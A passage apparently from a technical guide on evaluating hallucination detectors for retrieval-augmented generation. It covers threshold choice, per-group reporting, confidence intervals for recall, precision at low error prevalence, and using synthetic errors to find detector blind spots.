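Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels aren't human-certified, and using a shared procedure doesn't make them right. GPT-4o-mini labels responses mainly by comparing them with reference answers, so a label may show whether a response is correct rather than whether the source supports it. The data is split so that each part has the same share of errors, but this alone doesn't keep related questions in the same part.

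### Reporting a score

A useful report lets readers see which errors a detector finds and how the test might have helped it. The following steps cover the main problems:

1. **Set the threshold on other data.** Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on the test set because error rates there differed from those in their validation data. In RAGTruth's question answering, for example, 29.6% of all responses contain errors, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but only about 18% of those in the test set do. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate on validation data, since that rate doesn't depend on prevalence.
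2. **Separate the groups.** Each recipe, task and model that wrote responses needs its own score. If the report also gives an overall figure, it should average the groups' scores instead of pooling their responses.
3. **Put natural errors beside synthetic ones.** The two tests should use the same kind of sources and the same threshold.
4. **Give more than F1.** Each row needs the number of supported and unsupported responses, prevalence, recall, the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy or AUROC.
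5. **Add baselines.** These include the response-only and source-only classifiers from the dataset audit, and a rule that knows only the task and which model wrote the response.
6. **Describe the natural sample.** Readers need to know who labelled it and whether it is random. A set like FaithBench, which selects difficult cases, can't stand in for ordinary responses.

The core of such a report could look like this table, which uses invented numbers. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of a response-only classifier.

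| Test | Unsupported / supported | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped dates, answers | 200 / 200 | 50% | 94% | 10% | 92% | 0.92 | 71% |
| Added details, answers | 200 / 200 | 50% | 72% | 10% | 81% | 0.79 | 58% |
| Natural errors, answers | 100 / 456 | 18% | 85% | 20% | 82.5% | 0.62 | 60% |
| Natural errors, summaries | 40 / 360 | 10% | 70% | 15% | 77.5% | 0.46 | 57% |

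F1 is much lower on natural errors in answers than on added details, although balanced accuracy is slightly higher. The high score on swapped dates is the most suspect, because a classifier can reach 71% there without seeing the source.

### How many natural errors to collect

How precisely a test measures recall depends on how many unsupported responses it contains. For an observed recall *r* on *n* unsupported responses, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

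(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For a detector that catches 85% of the errors in its test, the results are:

| Natural errors | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% | 31 points |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% | 14 points |
| 400 | 340 | 81% to 88% | 7 points |

Twenty errors can show that a detector hardly works, but they can't distinguish a mediocre detector from a very good one. A hundred are enough for a rough estimate. Beyond that, halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many errors.

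Finding 400 errors requires labelling about 2,200 responses at 18% prevalence, and over 9,000 at GPT-4's rate of about 4% on RAGTruth's questions. The formula assumes independent examples and correct labels, so the real uncertainty is often larger.

Comparing two detectors can take fewer examples if both judge the same responses. Suppose each misses 15 of 100 errors. If they miss the same 15, they probably share a weakness, but if their misses don't overlap, combining them could help. Testing whether one has better recall requires counting only the errors that one detector caught and the other missed.

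### Precision in use

A detector with 85% recall and a 20% false positive rate would give these results on 10,000 responses, if both rates stayed the same:

| Prevalence | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 18% | 1,530 | 270 | 1,640 | 48% |
| 3% | 255 | 45 | 1,940 | 12% |

At 3% prevalence, about one in nine flagged responses would contain an error. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 2.6%. The detector could still be useful for deciding what to check, because only 0.6% of the responses it passes would contain errors, compared with 3% of all responses.

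Uncertainty about recall hardly affects the precision estimate when errors are this rare. As recall varies across the interval in the previous table, from 64% to 95%, precision would range only from 9% to 13%. Halving the false positive rate to 10% would raise precision to 21%. Developers of detectors for accurate models therefore need a large sample of ordinary supported responses to measure the false positive rate, and this is easier to collect than a large sample of errors.

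Either rate may change with a new model or a new kind of document. A team that deploys a detector can check by labelling a random sample of flagged responses and another of passed ones. Labelling only the flagged responses would measure the detector's precision but not how many errors it misses.

### Finding the errors that a detector misses

Synthetic negatives are still useful for finding which types of error a detector misses, because natural sets often contain too few of each type. In the Trivia+ test set, Chen and colleagues' judge caught 83% of the answers that contradicted the source and 74% of those that added details the source didn't mention. But the published percentages imply that only 27 answers had added details. The 95% interval for the 74% is therefore 55% to 87%, which is too wide to tell whether the judge is worse at finding added details than contradictions.

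A builder can write 400 responses with added details and another 400 with contradictions, using the same sources and keeping length and style similar. They can then vary one thing at a time, such as whether the relevant sentence comes early or late in the source, or whether checking the response requires one fact or two. Writing the errors deliberately also lets them test errors that are rare but serious, such as a wrong drug dose.

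Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. If people have confirmed the labels and the detector misses 40% of the added details, it has a weakness worth investigating. A detector that catches 98% may have done so only because the errors were obvious or because the method used to create them left recognisable patterns.

Once a developer knows which type of error the detector misses, they can train it on matched examples of that type and test it again on both synthetic and natural errors. If recall improves only on the synthetic errors, and the natural set is large enough to show an improvement, the detector has probably learned to recognize how the synthetic errors were generated.
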